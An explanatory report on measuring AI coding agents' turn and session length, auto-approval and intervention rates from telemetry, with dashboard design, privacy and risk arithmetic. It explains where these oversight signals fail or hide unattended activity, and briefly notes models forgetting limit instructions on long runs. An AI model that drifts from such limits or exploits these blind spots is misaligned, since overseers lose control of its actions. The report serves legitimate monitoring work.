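# Session Length, Auto-Approval and Intervention Rates as Oversight Signals for AI Agents

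## What the three signals are and why organisations use them

Session length, auto-approval rate and intervention rate measure how long an AI agent works without a person, how many of its actions run without a human decision, and how often people step in. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, and organisations take these measurements from its activity logs. Agent developers, employers and security teams use them as signs of risk and of how well people are supervising. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed all three together. Most public evidence about them concerns agents that write software, and much of it comes from the companies that sell those agents.

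### How an agent works

A language model alone produces only text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools and carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the person's request and standing instructions. The model returns either a message for the person or a request for a tool call, which is one action, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. If the model requests a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. That message may be a report of finished work or a question.

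Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. It uses each result in choosing the next step, so nobody writes the sequence in advance. While the agent works, the developer can watch, stop it with a key press, type a correction for it to pick up between steps, or leave the room.

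A turn starts with a human input and ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the person interrupts. The test-fixing turn has about half a dozen tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. A session is a series of turns in one continuing piece of work, and each new turn starts from the history of the earlier ones. People can close a session and resume it later, so its elapsed time may include long periods when nothing ran.

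"Turn" also has a conflicting technical use. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents into other software, defines a turn as one pass through the loop. A request to fix the tests in one file is then four turns, three with tool calls and one with the closing message. Under the definition in Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the same work is one turn. If the developer interrupted once during that request, the rate would be one interruption per turn by the glossary's definition and one per four turns by the SDK's. The glossary's definition is more useful for oversight because it marks the interval in which the agent may work without human input.

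### Permission prompts, sandboxes and the range of settings

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The harness issues the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, Claude Code enforces the rules, and instructions to the model do not change what the program allows. A developer who keeps seeing the same harmless request can save an allow-rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. A typical allow-rule covers the command that runs a project's tests.

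A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. On a developer's own machine, the default sandbox typically lets Codex write only within the current project and turns off network access. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the tool Codex uses to run commands, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

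Between approving nearly every action and approving none lie several intermediate settings. Those that Anthropic and OpenAI document line up roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | What runs without a person's decision | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about most actions | Mainly reading | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox, approvals on request |
| Ask at a boundary | Edits in the project folder, and some or all commands there | Accept-edits mode | Auto preset |
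| Let a second model review | Routine actions, plus others that the second model approves | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Refuse instead of asking | Reading, plus any actions approved in advance | Don't-ask mode | Read-only sandbox, approvals set to "never" |
| Ask about almost nothing | Nearly every action | Bypass-permissions mode | Full access |

The second model in the third row is a reviewer model, a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Auto-approval means any arrangement under which actions run without a person deciding on each one. It includes a narrow allow-rule for a test command, a reviewer model that checks every risky step, and bypass mode, which turns off all permission prompts.

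Even in bypass mode, Claude Code still prompts the user before a few actions, such as a recognised command to delete the user's home directory, although the user can remove that prompt too. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. Codex users can switch off approvals and keep the sandbox, but the full-access setting, as OpenAI defines it, removes both.

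Default settings also affect auto-approval rates. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Current versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise. A high share of auto-approved work may therefore reflect the vendor's default rather than a user's decision to trust the agent more.

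### The signals and the inferences people draw from them

An organisation can measure the length of single turns or whole sessions. People usually infer that longer runs mean more autonomy, because an agent that works for an hour without stopping has made an hour's worth of choices that nobody directed. However, Anthropic's study calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy" for autonomy. In the test-fixing example, a slow test suite could account for most of the turn's length, and a faster computer would shorten the turn without giving the developer any more control.

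Organisations can measure auto-approval as a share of sessions or of individual actions. People commonly take a high share to mean less scrutiny, since a person sees fewer actions before they run. A related measurement is the approval rate, the share of permission prompts that people approve. An approval rate close to 100 per cent may mean that the agent proposed only sensible actions or that the person stopped reading the prompts. The approval rate excludes actions that run without a prompt, which count towards auto-approval.

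An intervention rate is the number of human interventions of a stated kind per turn, session or action. These kinds include interruptions, which stop the agent in the middle of a turn, and pushback, which is a correction, a rejection or a report of failure after the turn has ended. An agent-initiated stop, in which the agent pauses to ask a question or seek confirmation, also brings the person back into the work, but it is not a human intervention. A count that combined these stops with interruptions would rise if a new model asked more questions.

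Frequent intervention may mean that an agent keeps going wrong and people keep having to rescue it, or that attentive supervisors are correcting small errors early. Low rates are just as ambiguous, since both a reliable agent and an absent supervisor produce few interventions. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to know what the interventions were about and what happened in the turns where nobody intervened.

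### Exposure, attention and harm

Much of the confusion about these signals comes from using them to stand for three separate things. Exposure is how much an agent can do between one human check and the next, which depends on how many actions it takes and what those actions can reach. Attention is whether a person reads the proposed command, understands it and is ready to refuse it. Harm is what goes wrong and how badly.

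Attention and exposure can vary independently in the test-fixing example. A developer may let the agent run for an hour without prompts in a sandbox that holds a disposable copy of the project. Attention is close to zero, but exposure is modest because the worst outcome is a ruined copy. Another developer may approve every command by hand while the agent has access to a live customer database. If that developer approves without reading, the approvals record supervision that did not take place, and one of those commands could delete the customers' data. Prompt counts are also a poor guide to what an agent can reach. Codex never asks for approval in a read-only sandbox with approvals set to "never", where it can only read files, or under full access, where it has no sandbox.

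*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring AI agents separately on impact and oversight by inspecting the code that runs them. This method assesses how a system is built, so it can identify a system with wide reach before there are any logs, but it cannot show whether a particular person was paying attention at a particular time.

A simple piece of accounting makes the relation to harm more exact. Number the actions in a stretch of work, and for each action i let p be the chance that it is dangerous, c the chance that a reviewer blocks it if it is, and s the damage if it runs. Then:

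expected harm = Σ pᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) × sᵢ

A longer turn usually contains more actions, which adds terms to the sum. Auto-approval changes who does the blocking and so changes c, but c could rise or fall, since a reviewer model could block more dangerous actions than a distracted person or fewer than a careful one. A high intervention rate may go with a high c, if people are alert, or with a high p, if the agent errs often. The sum is a simplification because it leaves out damage that arises only when individually harmless steps combine.

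None of the three signals measures how severe an action is or whether it can be undone. Listing the contents of a folder and wiping a database each count as one tool call, and the wipe may take less time. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the developer can restore the old version, but *How Claude Code works* warns that these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. To assess risk, Anthropic's study had to add a separate score, for which a model rated individual tool calls from 1 to 10.

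### Who collects the signals, and why

Agent developers have the widest view because they receive usage data from many customers. They use it to improve their products and to publish research. A later Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, for instance, drew on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. Outside researchers seldom have comparable data and depend largely on what developers choose to release, so the developers' figures carry unusual weight, even though they have a commercial interest in showing that people can safely leave their agents to work alone.

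Employers and their security teams collect the logs for more immediate purposes. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company manages its own staff's use of Codex. The agent can export records of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked or permitted network connections. When security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, a second AI agent reviews these records and sends its analysis to the security team, which must distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation. OpenAI also uses the records to track how adoption is changing inside the company and how often the sandbox blocks an action or triggers a prompt.

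In the security case, organisations use the log to explain one event that another alarm has already flagged. Reading a rate as a warning sign is a more ambitious use of the same data, because it assumes that a change in the ordinary numbers is evidence about events that no alarm has caught.

Organisations rely on the signals anyway mainly because they are easy to collect. Claude Code, for example, already writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, which is how it can resume a session. An organisation can extract start and stop times or refused prompts from such records with little extra work. Harm is much harder to count. Serious incidents are rare, so a single organisation may go months without one and have nothing to compare its numbers against. They also come to light late. If an agent exposes a password in a code repository, the loss may follow long after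 the session has ended, and the log of that session will look normal.

Labelling harm also takes a lot of work, because it requires reconstructing what the person wanted, what the agent did and what the consequences were. Even with full access to its own traffic, Anthropic could not determine whether some of the riskiest-looking actions in its data, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. Attention is even harder to observe, because a log can record that a person clicked "approve" and how long that took, but not whether the person understood the command.

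## Recording the signals and building a dashboard

Claude Code and Codex can both export records of their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and logs to a monitoring system. Export is off by default in both products. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry guide for Claude Code, describes three kinds of record. Metrics are running totals, such as the number of sessions started. Events are single time-stamped entries, such as one permission decision. Traces, which are still in beta and need a further setting, show how long each step took and where it came in the turn. An overall approval rate for Claude Code can't be calculated from metrics alone, because the only metric for permission decisions covers file edits but not commands.

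### Events within a turn

Claude Code records the input that starts a turn as a `user_prompt` event, and Codex records it as `codex.user_prompt`. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also records this event when the program starts a turn on its own, so counting these events overstates human input. An analyst who treats each event as a human intervention will split one long unattended stretch into several short turns.

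Claude Code's traces contain a `claude_code.interaction` record for each prompt, and the `interaction.duration_ms` field gives the turn's wall-clock duration. Without traces, an analyst can estimate when the turn ended from the last event with the same `prompt.id`, which links a prompt to everything that follows it until the next prompt. For Codex, an analyst can make a similar estimate by measuring the time from a prompt to the last event before the next prompt.

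The log should contain a decision for every tool call and a result for every call that runs. In Claude Code, `tool_decision` records whether the call went ahead and where the decision came from, while `tool_result` records whether the call succeeded and how long it ran. An analyst can match the two by their shared `tool_use_id`. A refused call has no result, so a team that collected only `tool_result` events would calculate an approval rate of 100 per cent.

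Only the traces record how long a person takes to answer a permission prompt, in the `duration_ms` field of `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`. The parent record for the tool call also has a `duration_ms` field, but it includes both the wait for permission and the time the tool ran. A test command that seems to have taken 20 minutes may have waited 19 minutes for permission and run for one.

Interruptions and agent-initiated stops are harder to recover. The Claude Code guide lists no event for a person stopping the agent mid-turn or for the agent asking a question. The closest value, `user_abort`, appears when someone dismisses a permission prompt without answering, so it doesn't appear when a developer stops the agent during a long test run with no prompt open. A question from the agent ends the turn in the same way as a report of finished work. An organisation therefore has to extract interruptions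 and questions from session transcripts, or write its own events if it controls the harness. For its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for each, so any errors Claude made in reading them affect the results.

The main fields line up as follows. Claude Code's event names carry the prefix `claude_code.`, which the table omits.

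| What to record | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Input that starts a turn | `user_prompt`, with `prompt.id` | `codex.user_prompt` |
| Length of the turn | `interaction.duration_ms` (traces) | Estimate from event times |
| Decision on a tool call | `tool_decision`, with `decision` and `source` | `codex.tool_decision` |
| Time taken to decide | `tool.blocked_on_user`, with `duration_ms` (traces) | Estimate from event times |
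| Outcome of a tool call | `tool_result` | `codex.tool_result` |
| Permission settings | `permission_mode_changed` | `codex.conversation_starts` |
| Session | `session.id` | `conversation.id` |

### Who or what made the decision

The `source` field in Claude Code's `tool_decision` event roughly separates people's decisions from automatic ones. Four values refer to a person at a prompt. `user_temporary` is a one-off approval, `user_permanent` is an approval that also saves an allow-rule, `user_reject` is a refusal, and `user_abort` is a dismissed prompt. `hook` means a script supplied by the user or organisation returned the decision. Nearly everything else falls under `config`, which covers allow-rules, refusal rules, company policy, the permission mode, earlier grants for the same session and inherently safe tools. The event does not show which of these applied, so a file read and a command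 that ran because bypass mode was on both appear as `config`.

The meaning of the values also depends on how the agent runs. When a developer at a terminal saves an allow-rule, Claude Code records `user_permanent` once and `config` for each later call that matches the rule. In sessions that run through the Agent SDK or without an interactive terminal, it records `user_permanent` for later matches too. If a script makes 200 calls under one saved rule in such a session, counting each `user_permanent` as a human decision gives 200 approvals when a person made at most one. The two kinds of session therefore need separate counts.

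Version changes can produce similar errors. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some technical failures of the permission request as `user_reject`, but it now records them as `config`. A company that updated would see recorded refusals fall even if its staff behaved the same way, so each record needs to include the Claude Code version.

Logs should label decisions made by reviewer models separately. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide for Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, the event for a reviewer model's decision still gives `config` as the source but adds a `classifier_verdict` field. Its values are `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` and `unavailable`, and Cowork refuses the call for either of the last two because the reviewer has not reached a usable answer. A rise in `unavailable` therefore points to a technical fault, while a rise in `block` may mean that the agent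 is proposing riskier actions. For Codex, OpenAI documents only configuration and user as decision sources in the exported event, although the Codex app lists automatic reviews separately, with outcomes that include approved, denied and timed out.

An organisation that combines several products will usually have to add its own field for who or what made each decision, with separate values for a person, a fixed rule or mode, a script and a reviewer model. If the logs don't show what made a decision, it should go under "unknown", because counting it as automatic would make the auto-approval rate look more exact than it is.

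### Linking events into sessions

Claude Code attaches a `session.id` to its events, and Codex attaches a `conversation.id`. Codex also produces one trace per session, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), so the steps of a session are already grouped. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish Research, whose company sells software for measuring engineering teams, combined turns into sessions to compare them with productivity data from GitHub.

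Some user actions make a session's identifier or event counter unreliable for tracking a piece of work. If a developer clears the conversation in Claude Code and continues the same task, the program assigns a new `session.id` and the log shows two short sessions. If the developer closes a session and resumes it the next day, the identifier stays the same but the event counter restarts, so sorting by the counter mixes the two days together. Anthropic advises sorting by time stamp and using the counter only to order events with the same time stamp.

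Agents can also start subagents to work on parts of a task. Claude Code marks each subagent's tool calls with an `agent_id` and nests them under the call that started the subagent. These calls should count toward the session's total, since each can do as much damage as a call from the main agent. The subagents' running times should not be added to the turn's length, because subagents can run in parallel. Three that run together for ten minutes do 30 minutes of work in a turn that lasts a little over ten.

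Once the events are in order, session length can be measured in at least three ways. Clock length runs from the first event to the last. Agent work is the total length of the turns. Active time, which Claude Code records as `active_time.total`, leaves out idle time but includes both the agent's work (labeled `cli`) and the person's typing and reading (labeled `user`). Clock length is the least useful for oversight because it includes idle time. This is also true in Cowork, where a task can sit idle between prompts and then resume under its old identifier.

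In customer service, an agent's session is usually a conversation with one customer, and the closest equivalent to an intervention is an escalation, in which a member of staff takes over. The escalation rate is the share of conversations that end this way. It needs the same care as the rates for coding agents, because a handover can happen when a customer demands a person, when the agent gives up, or when a supervisor steps in uninvited. Only the supervisor's action is a human intervention in the sense used for coding agents. If the log records who started each handover, the three cases can be counted separately.

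### A worked session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the morning, goes to a meeting, comes back with a further request and finishes before lunch. The session lasts three hours by the clock, but its three turns take 40 seconds, 12 minutes and 2 minutes, not counting time spent waiting on permission prompts. The agent proposes 30 tool calls. Twenty only read files, six match an allow-rule for the test command, and four trigger a prompt. The developer approves three and refuses one. The developer also interrupts the agent once during the 12-minute turn.

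| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clock length | First event to last | 3 hours |
| Agent work | 40 s + 12 min + 2 min | 14 min 40 s |
| Approval rate | 3 approvals ÷ 4 prompts | 75% |
| Actions without a human decision | (20 + 6) ÷ 30 proposed calls | 87% |
| Interruptions per session | 1 ÷ 1 session | 1 |
| Interruptions per turn | 1 ÷ 3 turns | 1 in 3 |

The agent worked for about 8 per cent of the session's clock length. If the developer had left one of the prompts open during a 30-minute meeting, `interaction.duration_ms` would have included the wait, and the turns would have totalled 44 minutes 40 seconds. Subtracting the `blocked_on_user` time restores the original figure.

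Small changes in the denominator also alter the other results. The 87 per cent figure counts all proposed calls, including the one the developer refused. Of the 29 calls that ran, 26 (90 per cent) had no human decision. Without the 20 file reads, the figure is six of ten calls, or 60 per cent. This last figure is the most informative about risk in this session because it covers the calls that could change something. Claude Code's default export would not be enough to calculate it reliably. All 26 automatic decisions have the source `config`, and although the tool's name identifies an ordinary file read, an analyst may need a command's text to tell whether it changed anything.

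Anthropic's study measured auto-approval as the share of sessions in which people let the agent run without any manual approval. This session would not count as auto-approved by that measure, because the developer answered four prompts, even though 87 per cent of the actions had no human decision. A company that compared its own 87 per cent with the 20 to 40 per cent in Anthropic's study would be comparing a share of actions with a share of sessions.

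A dashboard can combine approval rates from several sessions in two ways. Suppose a developer approves 3 of 4 prompts in one session and all 96 in another. The average of the two sessions' rates is 87.5 per cent, but the pooled rate across all 100 prompts is 99 per cent. The pooled rate describes the typical prompt and gives most weight to the busiest sessions, whereas the average describes the typical session. A dashboard can use either if it is clearly labelled as pooled or averaged.

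The worked session has one interruption and one refusal, so a chart of "interventions" could correctly show one or two, depending on whether it counts refusals. Interruptions, refusals, pushback and agent-initiated stops each need their own line.

### The dashboard, panel by panel

Ready-made dashboards are designed mostly to track spending and adoption. Dynatrace, a monitoring software company, offers one for Claude Code that opens with total users, cost, tokens, sessions and active time. Permission decisions appear further down as part of tool activity. An oversight dashboard can use the same events but needs to arrange them differently.

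The dashboard should begin with coverage, the share of agent use that reaches the logs. Gaps are unlikely to be random. OpenAI warns that Codex cannot export telemetry from the command line when network access is off, unless the organisation makes an exception for the monitoring system. The most tightly confined sessions may therefore be missing. In Claude Code, developers can switch off an exporter in their own settings unless the company has fixed that setting centrally. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* states that Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file, so a downloaded project cannot redirect the logs. A simple check on coverage is to compare licence holders with the people who appear in the data.

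The panel for turn length should show percentiles, because a mean can hide rare long turns. If 999 turns last 45 seconds and one lasts 45 minutes, the mean is about 48 seconds, which barely reflects the turn in which the agent had the most room to act. In Anthropic's study, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Smaller organisations cannot use the 99.9th percentile, because with 1,000 turns a month it depends on only one or two of them. They can plot the median and the 95th percentile and list the longest turns individually. Company-wide percentiles have to come from the original turn lengths, since averaging the teams' percentiles gives a wrong answer.

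The dashboard should have a stacked chart of tool calls, divided by whether a fixed rule or mode, a script, a reviewer model, or a person made the permission decision. The approval rate should appear next to the chart with the number of prompts, because a rate of 100 per cent means very little if there were only three prompts. The number of prompts will fall as people save more allow-rules.

The most important split for this chart is by permission mode, because bypass and manual sessions differ by design. Claude Code writes a `permission_mode_changed` event with the old mode, the new mode and the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. A session that stays in bypass mode from start to finish produces no such event, so the company also has to log the starting mode. Codex includes the approval policy and sandbox settings in the event that opens each session, and Cowork attaches the mode to each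 decision.

Splitting by consequence requires some judgement about what a command does. Claude Code's traces can record a command's broad class, such as version control or package management, without exporting its text. This protects privacy, but it puts `git status`, which only displays information, in the same class as `git push --force`, which can overwrite colleagues' work on a shared server. A company can improve on this by listing the commands and outside tools whose effects are hard to undo in its own systems. Few calls will match the list. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls on its public API, through which other companies use its models, appeared irreversible. If all of those calls had moved from human approval to automatic approval, the overall auto-approval share would have risen by 0.8 percentage points, which few people would have noticed. A separate panel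 for irreversible calls would have shown a rise from 0 to 100 per cent.

Task type and user experience take more preparation. Claude Code can attach the repository name and labels for the team or department, but these don't show what kind of work was done. To record that, a company has to use labels from its ticketing system or have a model classify the sessions. It can measure experience by counting each person's earlier sessions. The `user.id` field is unreliable for this because it identifies an installation of the program, so an experienced developer with a new laptop would look like a beginner. The account identifier is better where people sign in with an account. Developers who connect with an API key or through Amazon's or Google's cloud services have no such identifier, so the company has to supply one.

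The dashboard should also show decision time as a distribution, using only decisions made by people. If automatic decisions are included, their near-zero times will pull the median down and make attentive people look careless. Very long times are ambiguous, since someone may have spent ten minutes studying a command or ten minutes away from the desk. Decision time is more informative when plotted against how consequential the action is, because a two-second approval means something different for a folder listing than for a database change.

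Every panel should let the reader open the sessions behind a number. A jump in interruptions could come from a bad model update, a slow test server or one team's new project, and reading the transcripts is the way to find out which. Claude Code deletes transcripts from the user's machine after 30 days by default, so a company that discovers a leak two months later will have only the counts unless it kept a copy of the transcripts. The transcript format is internal to Claude Code and can change with any release, so the links need checking after updates. Once the company has chosen alert limits, it can add them to the same panels.

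### When the mix of users changes

A company-wide average can move although nobody has changed their behaviour. Suppose new users run 1,000 sessions a month and fully auto-approve 20 per cent of them, while experienced users run another 1,000 and fully auto-approve 40 per cent. These rates are close to the ones Anthropic found for people with fewer than 50 sessions and people with about 750. The average is:

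(200 + 400) ÷ 2,000 = 30 per cent

The company then hires more staff, and new users' sessions triple to 3,000. Each group continues exactly as before:

(600 + 400) ÷ 4,000 = 25 per cent

The number of fully auto-approved sessions has risen from 600 to 1,000, but a manager who sees only the average might conclude that supervision has become tighter.

The same shift can conceal a real change. If the experienced users had raised their rate from 40 to 60 per cent while the number of sessions from new users tripled, the average would have stayed at 30 per cent: (600 + 600) ÷ 4,000. A chart with one line per group would show the rise.

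Where a single figure is unavoidable, the company can hold the mix constant. It gives each group a fixed weight w, multiplies the weight by that group's current rate r and adds the results:

adjusted rate = Σ w × r

With weights of one half each, the adjusted rate stays at 30 per cent after the hiring and rises to 40 per cent when the experienced users' rate rises to 60 per cent. The company can choose different weights, but it should keep them the same throughout the period it is comparing. The method corrects only for changes in the mix of the groups it includes. If the new staff also work on riskier projects, the company needs to split the data by project risk as well.

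Growth of this size is realistic, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic suggested that the larger and more varied user base was one reason the longest turns became somewhat shorter in those weeks, but it could not separate that effect from others, such as people returning from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

### What providers and employers can see

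A model provider often sees less of an agent's activity than the business running the agent. The provider can follow sessions in its own coding agent from start to finish, but requests from agents that other businesses build on its API arrive one at a time. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link these requests into sessions. For that traffic it analysed 998,481 separate tool calls, which cannot be used to calculate turn length or interruption rate. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps.

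Human review may happen where the provider cannot see it. A business's agent might prepare 200 supplier payments overnight, for example, and an accountant might check them all in the morning and reject four. The provider's data would show 200 tool calls with no person involved, although no payment was made without approval. A request can also appear to involve a person when nobody is directing the agent, because it contains human-written text that the agent is moderating or analysing. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The study's estimate that 73 per cent of tool calls had a person in the loop is therefore probably too high as a measure of what the transcripts contain, even though it misses review that took place elsewhere.

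Employers can fill some of these gaps because they control the surrounding systems. They can match a session to the later code review, as Jellyfish Research did in part by joining Claude Code telemetry to GitHub data, or match a payment to the accountant's decision. But they miss some activity, such as agents that staff run on personal accounts. An employer also sees only its own use, so if interruptions suddenly change after a model release, it cannot tell whether the change is local or affects every customer. The provider could check this across customers of its own product.

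### Privacy of the people in the logs

These records describe workers as well as agents. A table of permission decisions shows when each person was at the keyboard, how quickly they answered and how often they refused. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic, so for many of them the log covers about half a standard working week.

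The default settings do more to keep content out of the records than to keep people from being identified. By default, Claude Code and Codex both leave out the text of prompts, and Claude Code also leaves out the arguments of tool calls, such as the commands themselves. Codex includes a snippet of each tool's output. When people sign in to Claude Code or Cowork with an Anthropic account, every event sent to the employer's monitoring system includes their email address. Cowork's metadata-only setting keeps the address and the names of any folders the person has connected to a task. Anthropic leaves it to the employer to filter these out when the data arrives.

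Investigators need more than the default settings record. Commands and prompts are often the only way to learn why an agent did something, but they can also contain passwords, customers' data and private remarks. OpenAI advises customers to leave prompt logging off unless their policy permits it, to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive, and to limit who can access the records and how long they are kept. OpenAI's published configuration for its own internal use of Codex has prompt logging on, because its security staff use the original request to interpret alerts.

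A company can reduce the conflict by separating the dashboard from the investigation file. The dashboard has to link each person's sessions to measure experience, but it does not need names. Software can replace each email address with a stable code before the data reach the dashboard, and a small group can hold the key to the codes for use after an incident. Charts can leave out teams so small that a reader could guess who is who. Workers should know what the system records and who can open it, and in many countries employers have legal duties to inform or consult them. If a company uses the figures to rank individuals, people who know that a manager counts their refusals may change how they answer prompts.

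Grouping also makes safety problems harder to spot. Anthropic's study excluded any cluster of activity that too few customers shared, which protected those customers but left rare uses out of the results. An employer that hides small groups will miss similar cases, such as the only two people who let an agent work on the payroll system. The employer can still send their sessions to the small team that holds the key, under a rule set in advance for actions that consequential.

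## Reading session and turn length

Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds across all interactive use of the product. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level, so a typical user would have noticed no change in turn length. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, measured as a seven-day rolling average. It slipped back from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, and Anthropic put it at about 42 minutes in February.

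*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest turn data, drawn from a public collection of coding-agent sessions that a Stanford University team maintains. For Claude Code turns from January to September 2026, the median length was about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

The 45-minute and 55-minute figures come from very different samples, so they don't establish continued growth. Anthropic counted all its interactive users. SWE-chat covers 589 people who installed a logging tool from Entire.io and chose to publish their logs alongside public code. About 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and the dataset includes no private company code. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the log never reaches the public repository, so some failed sessions are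 missing too.

The SWE-chat percentile also pools data from the whole period, and it depends on few turns. The collection has about 229,000 prompts, and about 69 per cent of its sessions come from Claude Code. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of prompts, only about 160 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a few enthusiastic developers could have produced many of them.

Jellyfish Research has a third set of figures, from companies that use its software. Its method measures turns in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median of one minute is the lowest possible value. The method also counts idle gaps within a turn, which helps explain the distribution's much longer tail.

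| Source | Whose turns | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users | Sept 2025 to Feb 2026 | 40–55 s | Under 25 min, rising to over 45, then about 42 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who publish their Claude Code logs | Jan to Sept 2026 | About 20 s | 55 min |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code users at client companies | Spring 2026 | 1 min | 94 min |

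In all three samples, many turns are very short and a few run much longer, up to roughly an hour. An organisation can expect the same pattern in its own logs, but none of these numbers is a safe benchmark for its turn lengths.

### Why longer runs might do more harm

In the earlier sum for expected harm, each extra action adds a term. To turn that into a probability, suppose every action has the same chance h of doing harm after review, so that h = p × (1 − c). The chance that n actions all pass without harm is (1 − h)ⁿ, so:

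chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 1 in 2,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one harm is 1 per cent over 20 actions, 5 per cent over 100 and 39 per cent over 1,000. It reaches 50 per cent at nearly 1,400 actions.

This arithmetic is weaker evidence against long turns than it looks. Fifty turns of 20 actions also make 1,000 actions, so they carry the same 39 per cent chance. If the chance per action is constant, shorter turns help only when a person does something useful at the breaks. For example, a developer who checks in after 40 actions might notice a wrong assumption that would otherwise have led the agent to delete something at action 600.

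The chance may not stay constant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Some instructions are limits, such as an order not to publish anything, so an agent that forgets them becomes more dangerous as the run goes on.

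Suppose, for example, that an action's chance of causing harm rises steadily from 1 in 2,000 for the first action in a run to 1 in 500 for the thousandth. The chance of at least one harm in a single run of 1,000 actions is then 71 per cent. If the same actions are split into fifty runs of 20, each starting again at the lower rate, the chance is about 40 per cent. Under this assumption, shorter runs reduce the risk even if nobody checks anything at the breaks.

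OpenAI published no error rates, so the true slope is unknown. The slope also depends on the model. OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions better and reports that it then stayed aligned through longer runs. If the model forgets instructions because of the amount of text in its context, a new turn won't help, because the session's history carries over. The number of actions in the whole session would then be a better guide than the length of any single turn.

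The formula also treats actions as independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that led to the failure typically entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was about two-thirds of the run. This long gap suggests that length also adds risk by giving an early mistake more time to spread. The results do not show that early actions are riskier than late ones, because the sample contains only failures, the method picks out the earliest fault that contributed to each, and a Claude model did the annotation.

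### Why clock time misleads

Anthropic offers a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times faster. If the agent spent all of a 45-minute turn generating output, fast mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes. A dashboard would show a 60 per cent fall in turn length even though the agent took the same actions, and anyone watching would have less time to notice a mistake. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because fast mode does not speed up the tools. If 15 of the 45 minutes went on running tests, the turn would still take 27 minutes (30 ÷ 2.5 + 15).

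Waiting distorts the figures in the other direction. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load coding agents place on the computers that run their models, found that calls lasting over a minute made up 4.9 per cent of Claude's tool calls but 92 per cent of its tool time. Calls that finished within a second made up 70 per cent of the total but less than 1 per cent of the time. A long turn may therefore be an ordinary turn with one slow command. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing.

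Rules for removing idle time can also distort session length. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, kept gaps of up to 30 minutes and removed longer ones, so a silent test run counts in full as agent work if it lasts 29 minutes but not at all if it lasts 31.

Turn length also misses work that happens in parallel. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI ran no overlapping turns in the week that Johnston and colleagues studied in June 2026, but nearly 29 per cent of users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point. If one person starts five agents and each works for 20 minutes, the log contains five ordinary turns, but that person is responsible for 100 minutes of agent work done in 20. Adding up each user's agent time over a day captures this parallel work. The median OpenAI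 employee had 2.5 hours of agent time on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

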